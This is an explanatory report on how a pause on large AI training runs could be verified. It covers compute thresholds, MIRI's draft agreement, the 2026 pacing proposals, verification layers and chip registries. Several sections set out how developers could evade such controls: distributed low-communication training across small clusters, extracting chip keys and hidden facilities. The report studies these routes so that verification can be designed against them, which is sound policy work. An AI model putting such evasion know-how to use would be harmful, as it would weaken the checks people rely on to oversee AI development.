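# Verifying a pause on large AI training runs through chips and data centres

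## What a compute pause is and what would have to be checked

A compute pause is a rule that forbids anyone from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters want to hold back systems more capable than today's until people know how to make them safe. Existing models and the chips that run them could stay in use. The rule would have to bind rival companies and states, which have little reason to trust one another, so each would need some way to check on the others.

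### Training, inference and the counting of operations

AI models such as those behind chatbots are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights based on how well it does. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. A pause is hard to check largely because training and inference can use the same chips in the same buildings.

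Compute means both the amount of calculation and the hardware that supplies it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP used in it. These totals are usually written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, with a capital S, which is a speed in operations per second. The total is a rough proxy for what a model might be able to do, while the speed indicates what a group of chips could train.

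Large training runs need many chips. The total computation in a run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the duration. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, and a real run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip almost 800 years and 10,000 chips about a month. In ordinary training, every step changes weights that all the chips share, so the chips must exchange data continually over fast links, called the interconnect. Developers therefore put them together in data centres.

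In discussions of verification, the prover is the party that owns the hardware and must show that it is following the rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. Under an agreement between states, each state would be the prover for its own data centres and a verifier of other states' data centres.

### Two designs for a pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until this can be done safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) envisage a coalition led by the United States and China and a halt that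 might last for decades. One possible condition they name for lifting the halt is a years-long record of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The draft sorts training runs by total compute and bans those above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". A developer needs the coalition's approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and must train under its monitoring, with inspectors checking that the run uses only approved methods. Smaller runs need neither approval nor monitoring. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous abilities, and a limit that turned out too high could do enormous harm. By the estimates they use, two openly available models from 2025 exceeded the Strict Threshold, DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about 5 ×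 10^24.

The leading models of 2026 are probably a good deal further over the Strict Threshold, though not as far as outsiders had supposed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP (a hundred times the Strict Threshold), including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. backslashN considers this bad news for verification, because if leading models need less compute than people thought, smaller groups of chips, which may be unmonitored, could be enough to train them. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of the Claude models it released this year, so its largest may have used more.

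Any fixed limit also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as training methods improve. A single invention can reduce it by more. They quote one estimate that the transformer, the model architecture behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore permit more capable models every year unless someone kept lowering it. To address this, the draft would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the means of verification. Chips are of little help in checking compliance with this ban, so states would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with people who have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that there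 are thousands or tens of thousands of such people.

To verify the cap, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory onwards and monitor how both are used. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

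The "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, similarly aims for a temporary halt to all training above a compute threshold. The paper doesn't choose a threshold, but mentions that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer limiting compute to relying on tests of finished models for dangerous abilities, because tests find only the dangers somebody thought to look for, whereas regulators can measure compute objectively and early enough to intervene before the model exists. Tests have a secondary use in showing when a new model matches earlier performance with less compute, which the paper treats as a signal to lower the threshold. It recommends giving regulators the power to do so quickly.

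The proposal would act on compute at three points:

- Technical measures change the hardware itself, for instance with tamper-proof caps on the operations a chip may perform, licences that the chip needs in order to keep working, or limits on how many chips can work together.
- Traceability measures follow chips, components and buyers through the supply chain, with a global registry and identity checks on customers.
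- Regulatory measures decide who may make, sell or buy how many chips, through export controls and production quotas.

Each point needs someone to set the rule, someone to enforce it and someone to verify afterwards that it held. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with taxation, where a tax code defines what is due, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors later check the accounts.

Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work by MIRI researchers, so their design overlaps a good deal with that of Scher and colleagues. The two differ in how much they rely on the chip itself. A working hardware cap would stop a forbidden run early, and verifiers would only have to check that the cap was present and intact. But Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready for use, and that the hardware changes are the least ready. Scher and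 colleagues also want tamper-resistant controls on chips eventually, but they begin with inspectors. They argue that remote technical methods are at an early stage and that owners could probably get round them if nobody knew where the chips were.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

For most of its short history, this was a debate among researchers and campaigners. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies joined it with a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signatories. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warn that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also say that competition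 discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but do not yet ask it to use them.

Pacing is a broader idea than a pause. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. A pause is one way to do that, but the most prominent advocate of pacing, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, rejects it. In September, he called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation and described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".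 His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible.

The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the passages most relevant to training. The government could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun with smaller measures. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports an experimental 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks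 to the pretraining of the company's next model.

Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is much too little and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. In the group's model, the 60-to-90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from very wide distributions, so they are better evidence of how the two sides disagree than of how long any delay would be. Lifland thinks the second estimate is slightly too low.

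Other proposals from the same months would limit different quantities. Pachocki suggested that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and stay at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss, and notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would move a company's compute away from research on new capabilities without limiting the size of individual runs. Each company would log every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20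 per cent of the total. They do not think basic logging could withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

The verifier needs different information for each rule. To check a cap on training compute, it needs to know the size of each run. To check a waiting period, it needs to know which model is doing what work inside a company. Compute reallocation requires someone to decide which research counts as capabilities research. The cap is the crudest of these rules, but it requires the fewest judgements about what a computation is for.

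### What a verifier would have to establish

All of these rules pose much of the same verification problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. Whatever the rule, the verifier has to find out which models, data and code the prover's chips really worked on. The paper covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, and considers which verification methods would work even against a state determined to hide a violation.

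Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking the work that the prover declares, or reports to the verifier, and checking for work it does not declare. Suppose a company under a cap of 10^24 FLOP declares a training run of half that size. The verifier must first establish that the declaration is true, meaning that the model came from the run the company described, with the same data and code, and that no larger run was involved. It must also establish that the declared work meets the rule's requirements. For a compute cap, this takes little more than comparing two numbers, while a rule about dangerous capabilities would require testing the model.

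The verifier also has to check for undeclared uses of chips. Within a known data centre, the declared jobs have to account for all the chips' capacity, since any spare capacity might be training something else. Outside the known data centres, the verifier needs grounds to believe that no one has a hidden facility, or a large scattered stock of chips, that could do the forbidden training. Success at one of these tasks does not make up for failure at another, since even an exact audit of a declared data centre would not reveal a hidden one.

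Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could accomplish this:

1. Security features built into AI chips would make the chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps, devices on the cables between chips, would intercept the data passing along them so that the verifier could compare it with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters would show how much computing a data centre was doing, while separate trusted computers repeated samples of the declared work to see whether the results and the total agreed.
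4. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected, non-public way to report violations, and a reason to use it.
5. Interviewers would question the people who work on AI and look for inconsistencies in their answers.
6. National intelligence agencies would collect evidence of their own from human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals.

A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, but using several is safer because they fail in different ways. For example, a flaw in a chip's security would not stop a whistleblower from coming forward. States could set up the three layers that rely on people with relatively little preparation, but no one knows how well these would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. The three technical layers could provide much firmer evidence, but many of their components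 do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that a violator could probably circumvent these layers until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible way to overcome every obstacle they identified, but turning those plans into devices that a suspicious government would trust will take much more work.

They also caution that verification can do harm, since it may expose trade secrets, hinder innovation or concentrate information and power in whoever runs it. They add that inspecting chips cannot establish whether a model is safe, even if it proves that the model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations.

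### Why a training ban is harder to check than a shutdown

A much simpler rule could require everyone to switch off their AI chips. Verifiers would then have no declared workloads to confirm. At a known data centre, they would only need to check that the machines were off or gone, because any running AI chip would be a violation, whatever it was computing. Finding hidden facilities would still be just as hard.

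Under a ban on large training runs, a data centre may still use all its chips to serve existing models. For Scher and colleagues, chip monitoring therefore starts with determining whether chips are doing inference or training. To do this, the verifier has to learn something about the computation, which involves model weights, code and customers' data that the prover wants to keep secret. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing outputs, which is essentially inference done for the purpose of training. Since some training stays legal, the verifier also has to measure how much of it there is. The limit applies to the total over a whole run, so a single check of the chips is not enough.

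A pause also leaves less time to respond to a violation than dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. Under a pause, a country that openly abandoned the agreement could quickly start a forbidden run on its working chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that after dismantling, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter warning so that existing AI can stay in use, and are optimistic that strong verification would be enough if there is the political will to enforce the rules.

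That bargain depends on the existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if somebody has already trained a model that could cause catastrophe through inference alone, or that can do much of the work of AI research, limiting training is no longer enough and governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. In November 2025 they presented this as a reason to act early. Eight months later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

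## Why personal computers could stay outside the system

Almost any modern computer can train a small AI model, and inspectors could not visit them all. A compute pause is therefore practical only if most of these machines are too weak to violate it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a three-step approach in which the verifier locates the world's AI chips, excludes facilities that could not support a large training run, and checks that the remaining facilities are not running one. The second step would exclude personal computers.

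### How long a forbidden run would take

The time a training run takes follows from a simple formula:

time = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second × utilisation)

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed does 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Ten thousand of them would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months. Sixteen would need about five years for 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold in MIRI's draft agreement.

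Gaming cards are slower still. Nvidia's specifications for the GeForce RTX 5090, a top-end card launched in 2025, give a speed of about 2.1 × 10^14 operations per second at the same precision, a fifth of the H100's. At 40 per cent utilisation, one card would need almost 400 years to reach the Strict Threshold.

| Hardware | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
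| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| One RTX 5090 | 4 years | 380 years | 38,000 years |

Scher and colleagues make more optimistic assumptions, with 50 per cent utilisation and a lower numerical precision that doubles the H100's speed, and get two years instead of five for the 16 H100s. Under the same assumptions, the gaming card would still need about 150 years.

While chips, training methods and budgets are improving, a run that starts later can overtake one that started earlier, which limits how long a developer would be willing to wait. As a rough estimate, the longest worthwhile run, in years, is one divided by the sum of the three annual growth rates (continuously compounded). In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) takes this rule from earlier work by the research group Epoch AI and gets about four and a half months at today's rates. Under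 an agreement that slowed progress without stopping it, the figure rises to about two years. A pause would make long, slow runs more attractive, but in two years one gaming card would perform only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 200 times less than the Strict Threshold.

By the formula alone, 10,000 gaming cards working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in two weeks. The case for leaving personal computers out of the system therefore also depends on how hard it is to combine them.

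### Memory and home connections

A chip can work quickly only on data in its own memory. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 GB, and the H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 GB. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calculates that the gradients for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, take up about 1,340 GB. Gradients are the adjustments that the training software computes for the weights at every step. They would fill 42 of the gaming cards, and training also has to store the weights and other records. A single card can hold a much smaller model, but extra training improves a small model less and less.

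Copies of the model also have to exchange gradients at every training step, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate is roughly every ten seconds. Modern data centres have links of 400 gigabits per second or more. An average American home connection uploads at 57 megabits per second, according to figures Rahman quotes. Sending DeepSeek-R1's gradients once over that connection would take more than two days.

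### The limit in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement requires monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", meaning a group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. Scher and colleagues use capacity as the test because there is no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips. The agreement does not exempt personal computers by name, but a home computer with one or two RTX 5090 cards is far below the memory limit, since reaching it would take about 40.

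The draft sets the limit at 16 H100s partly so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, very few individuals own that much hardware, and internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second. The limit also fits the training thresholds. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s pass the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach the prohibited 10^24, which the draft's commentary calls somewhat impractical. Scher and colleagues think the small-scale training still possible on 16 H100s probably poses little risk, as long as the ban on AI research holds.

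A lower limit would be harder to enforce, since groups of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, but Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to come down to 8 H100-equivalents. The draft's limit is already very strict by past standards. Rahman notes that the reporting rules under an American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 applied only to clusters above 10^20 operations per second, more than 6,000 times that limit.

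Owners of smaller sets of chips could keep them without monitoring, but could not link them into a covered cluster or use them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that they notice if somebody is assembling a new cluster. The draft does not require a register of every such chip.

### Training spread over the internet

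The main objection to the exemption is that a developer could split a forbidden run among many sites, each too small for anyone to monitor. The draft would make this illegal, because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but verifiers would still have to detect it. Scher and Thiergart warned of the problem in 2024. While large runs are legal, developers prefer to use a few big data centres. A ban would give violators a reason to spread out, so verifiers might have to monitor even fairly small facilities.

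Distributed low-communication training, which researchers introduced in 2023 as DiLoCo, makes this conceivable. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the groups combine their results only occasionally. In a small test with two machines, Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that the technique cut the data passing between them from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Training is less efficient, however, because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

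Public runs of this kind are still small by the standards of the leading companies. The largest that Rahman found, as of May 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, over the internet. The model matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The run was well above the draft's Monitored Threshold and about half the Strict Threshold. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is the highest for any model in Epoch AI's database and about 2,000 times the figure for Covenant-72B.

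Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to find out how much further the technique could go, and whether a verifier can safely ignore chips that have only internet-grade connections. The simulated developer has plenty of money and two years, keeps each site to at most 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, and connects the sites at 100 megabits per second. The hardware for a run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.6 million. For a run of 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers, it costs $31 million, and for one of 10^26, the level in California's law SB 53, it costs $3.8 billion. The first figure is unsurprising, since by the draft's own estimate a single set of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years.

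Slow connections are a weaker barrier than the example of DeepSeek-R1 suggests. At the average American internet speed, the simulated cost of a 10^25 run is the same $31 million, and at the Chinese average it is $34 million. The cost rises steeply on slower connections, to $119 million at 30 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10. Rahman estimates that training at 100 megabits per second costs about three times as much as training in one place. That would deter a company that can legally use a data centre, but a company without that option might still accept the expense.

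However, the models would be worse than the FLOP totals imply. Some computation is wasted as the copies diverge, and limited memory at each site forces the developer to train a model that is too small for the computation used. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model no better than one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site. That is roughly how much computation Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at today's frontier. The simulation's figures support this only if developers can now reach the frontier with far less computation than most outside estimates assume.

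The results also extrapolate far beyond anything anyone has tried. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, then extended them 10 to 300 times in model size and up to 250 times in the number of copies. The simulation assumes that the developer never runs short of fresh training text and that all sites finish each round on time. It is cautious in other respects, because it usually assumes that performance falls off faster than the experiments suggest and does not allow for better techniques. Rahman considers it well established that such training can cross the legal thresholds, but treats the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain.

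The simulation is less worrying for personal computers than it first appears, because every configuration in it uses data-centre chips, usually in sets worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The sets behind the main results each have at least 1,280 GB of memory, at least 40 times as much as a gaming card. The simulation does undermine the exemption for small clusters of AI chips, and the idea that a slow connection is reason enough to exempt them.

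Rahman's recommendations also leave households alone. Capping home internet speeds would place an extreme burden on people who are not breaking the rules. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little, because most traffic is encrypted and this kind of training can generate less traffic than an average household connection carries. Rahman instead recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections at short notice and a memory limit on unregistered clusters. The memory limit of 1,280 GB, which the MIRI draft now includes, would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 run by roughly half. Violators would also need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and each additional site needs staff who might report the work. Rahman rates the limit as only moderately effective against both states and private groups.

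### Falling compute requirements

Even if nobody pooled small clusters, better training methods could eventually let a single one train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, the coalition would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster at the same rate to keep the same limit on what people can build. If this went on long enough, ordinary consumer computers would be able to train dangerous models, and monitoring data centres would no longer be sufficient.

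In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models set new performance records, which suggests that leading companies already need less compute to train highly capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress and no longer regards training compute as a sufficient guide to what a model can do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes a warning from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 could miss some highly capable models and that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers.

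Readers of backslashN's post disagreed about what this means for a pause. The post discusses Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances, assuming that every cluster large enough to use them would be monitored. If smaller clusters are enough, publication helps people running unmonitored ones. One commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that matching Anthropic's strongest public models would still take 10^26 FLOP or more. At that scale, the disclosure would matter far more for medium-sized data centres than for gaming cards, where it would matter very little.

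Small users may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the headline rate suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs and become valuable only as compute grows. An advance that saves a leading company three quarters of its compute might save a hobbyist almost none. Davidson's numerical examples are hypothetical, so the size of the effect is unclear.

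A developer with few chips could also start from an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that they cannot stop people from running these models, but they would limit further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. Further training can make a model considerably more capable. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, a gain that Kaplan credits to reinforcement learning. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would reach the 10^23 limit in six months, while one RTX 5090 would need almost 40 years. The draft's cluster limit therefore leaves a much smaller safety margin for modifying existing models than for training new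 ones, though a home computer is still far too slow.

### When the exemption would fail

The exemption for a single personal computer would become untenable if someone could train a dangerous model with about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the amount that one RTX 5090 can supply in two years. If such a model takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year, it would reach that level in about nine years. If the model takes only 10^25 FLOP today, this would happen in about seven years.

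Restrictions on research could delay that point considerably. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes that training methods would still improve by 50 per cent a year under the draft agreement. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the gaming card would then become a threat after about 24 years. That is a long time, but the halt in the draft agreement might also last for decades. Faster gaming cards would shorten the wait, as would a single invention as important as the transformer.

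The exemption could fail sooner if low-communication training started to work well across thousands of ordinary gaming cards. That would require methods that overcome each card's small memory without losing most of the computation, and Rahman's results do not show that this is possible. Public training runs would give some warning, especially if their developers reported how much memory each participant needed.

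The coalition could first respond by lowering the cluster limit. Under the draft, the head of its technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, and the change could last up to thirty days without the consent of the United States and China. But a cluster at a limit of 8 H100-equivalents already has only about as much memory as 20 gaming cards, so further cuts would soon reach equipment that individuals own. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and think it would be wrong to try.

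## Counting AI chips and registering who holds them

With personal computers excluded, the verifier must first find the world's AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would look for both the chips and the data centres that house them, but expect looking for chips to be more reliable. Separate data centres can increasingly work together as one, a hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and only a few companies make the chips. The usual proposal is therefore an official registry that records every AI chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction.

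### A short supply chain

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which store data close by. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks these parts for the four leading American designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and TSMC joins the two in a step called advanced packaging.

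Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are better stages for counting AI chips than processor fabrication. In 2024 and 2025, the four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors, because phones, PCs and networking equipment need the same factories. But they took 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging by the end of 2025, and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers produce both almost exclusively for AI, so an unexplained rise in either would be hard to attribute to demand for phones. Memory alone would not give the number of chips, because an Nvidia B300 carries 288 GB and an H200 only 141 GB.

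Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest sending inspectors to chip factories to establish how many chips they produce. Inspectors would have few factories to visit, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It would also be very difficult to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

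China has its own AI chips, mostly from Huawei, and a registry would need Chinese cooperation to count them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output might stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028, which is still enough hardware for very large training runs.

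### From the factory to the scrapheap

Under the design by Al Ramiah and colleagues, each chip above a performance threshold is registered when the manufacturer finishes it. A central database then logs its serial number, owner, location, declared purpose and every transfer between organisations or across borders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers, and would track each chip until it is destroyed. Owners would also have to report chips they take out of service. Without that report, an honest owner could not explain a missing chip at the next check. A working chip could also drop out of the record if owners did not have to prove that it had been destroyed.

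*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares counting chips with nuclear material accounting, in which states keep a running balance of their uranium and plutonium and inspectors check it against what they find. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer the example of Intelsat, which they describe as tracking and auditing the ownership of satellites. They admit that chips are harder to follow, because factories make millions a year, they are easy to carry, and they have many civilian uses. They still consider a registry feasible, particularly alongside audits of data centres.

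Those audits do not need to cover every chip. If 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing from a site, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95 times out of 100. However, sampling from the registry can reveal only registered chips that are missing, not chips that were never registered.

The registry also has to define an AI chip, and American export controls show how quickly a definition can become outdated. In October 2022, the US restricted chip exports based on calculating speed and network bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts that Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with about the same speed as the restricted A100 and H100 but less bandwidth. The US later revised its rules to cover the new chips, which a registry using the original definition would have left out.

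### Making an identifier hard to forge

Each registry entry must be reliably linked to one particular chip. The manufacturer could mark the chip physically or give it a digital identity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding a physical identifier during production, but does not settle how to do this cheaply without harming the chip.

A number printed on a chip's casing is easy to read but also easy to copy. A digital identity can be much harder to fake if the chip has to prove it. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip and gives the registry a matching public key. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a random message, which the chip signs with its private key. The verifier then tests the signature with the public key. An old signature won't work because the message changes every time, and another chip cannot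 produce the right signature without the private key.

Scher and Thiergart discuss such keys for chips that report their own location. They think the main danger is that somebody could extract the key and use another device to answer in the chip's place. One proposed defence is an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, so for some years identifiers would probably need to be backed up by physical checks.

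The registry also needs protection from tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to keep it on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which nobody can secretly change past entries. This would help rival states trust that the record had not been altered, but it would not ensure that the original entries were accurate.

### How many chips there are

No registry of this kind exists, so the best public figures are estimates. Epoch AI compiles them from companies' financial reports, analysts' estimates and press reports. It puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running, if chips take three months to go from sale to operation.

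The stock is growing fast. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI recorded roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate has held, the stock will have grown from 20 million in December 2025 to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

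Part of the growth comes from better chips. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, also by You, covers the AI chips that Broadcom supplies to Google. Shipments rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. A registry that recorded only the number of chips would have missed much of the increase in computing power.

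Ownership is concentrated, which should make a registry easier to start. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The rest belongs to Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and a large group that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identifies only as "Other".

These figures are much less exact than a registry would need. Most of the 90 per cent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some of its sales. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimates 680,000 H100s and H200s, with a range of 580,000 to 800,000. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's chips. The totals also leave out chips from smaller designers and do not subtract chips that owners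 have retired.

### What an error of a few per cent means

In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its ownership figures. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent. That is more than the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which cost about $35 billion and is one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Epoch AI puts that site at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

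The table shows what different errors in counting a stock of 20 million chips would amount to if all the miscounted chips worked together at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| Error in the count | H100-equivalents | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | Time to train with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 20,000 | 1.4 days | 5 months |
| 1 per cent | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |
| 5 per cent | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

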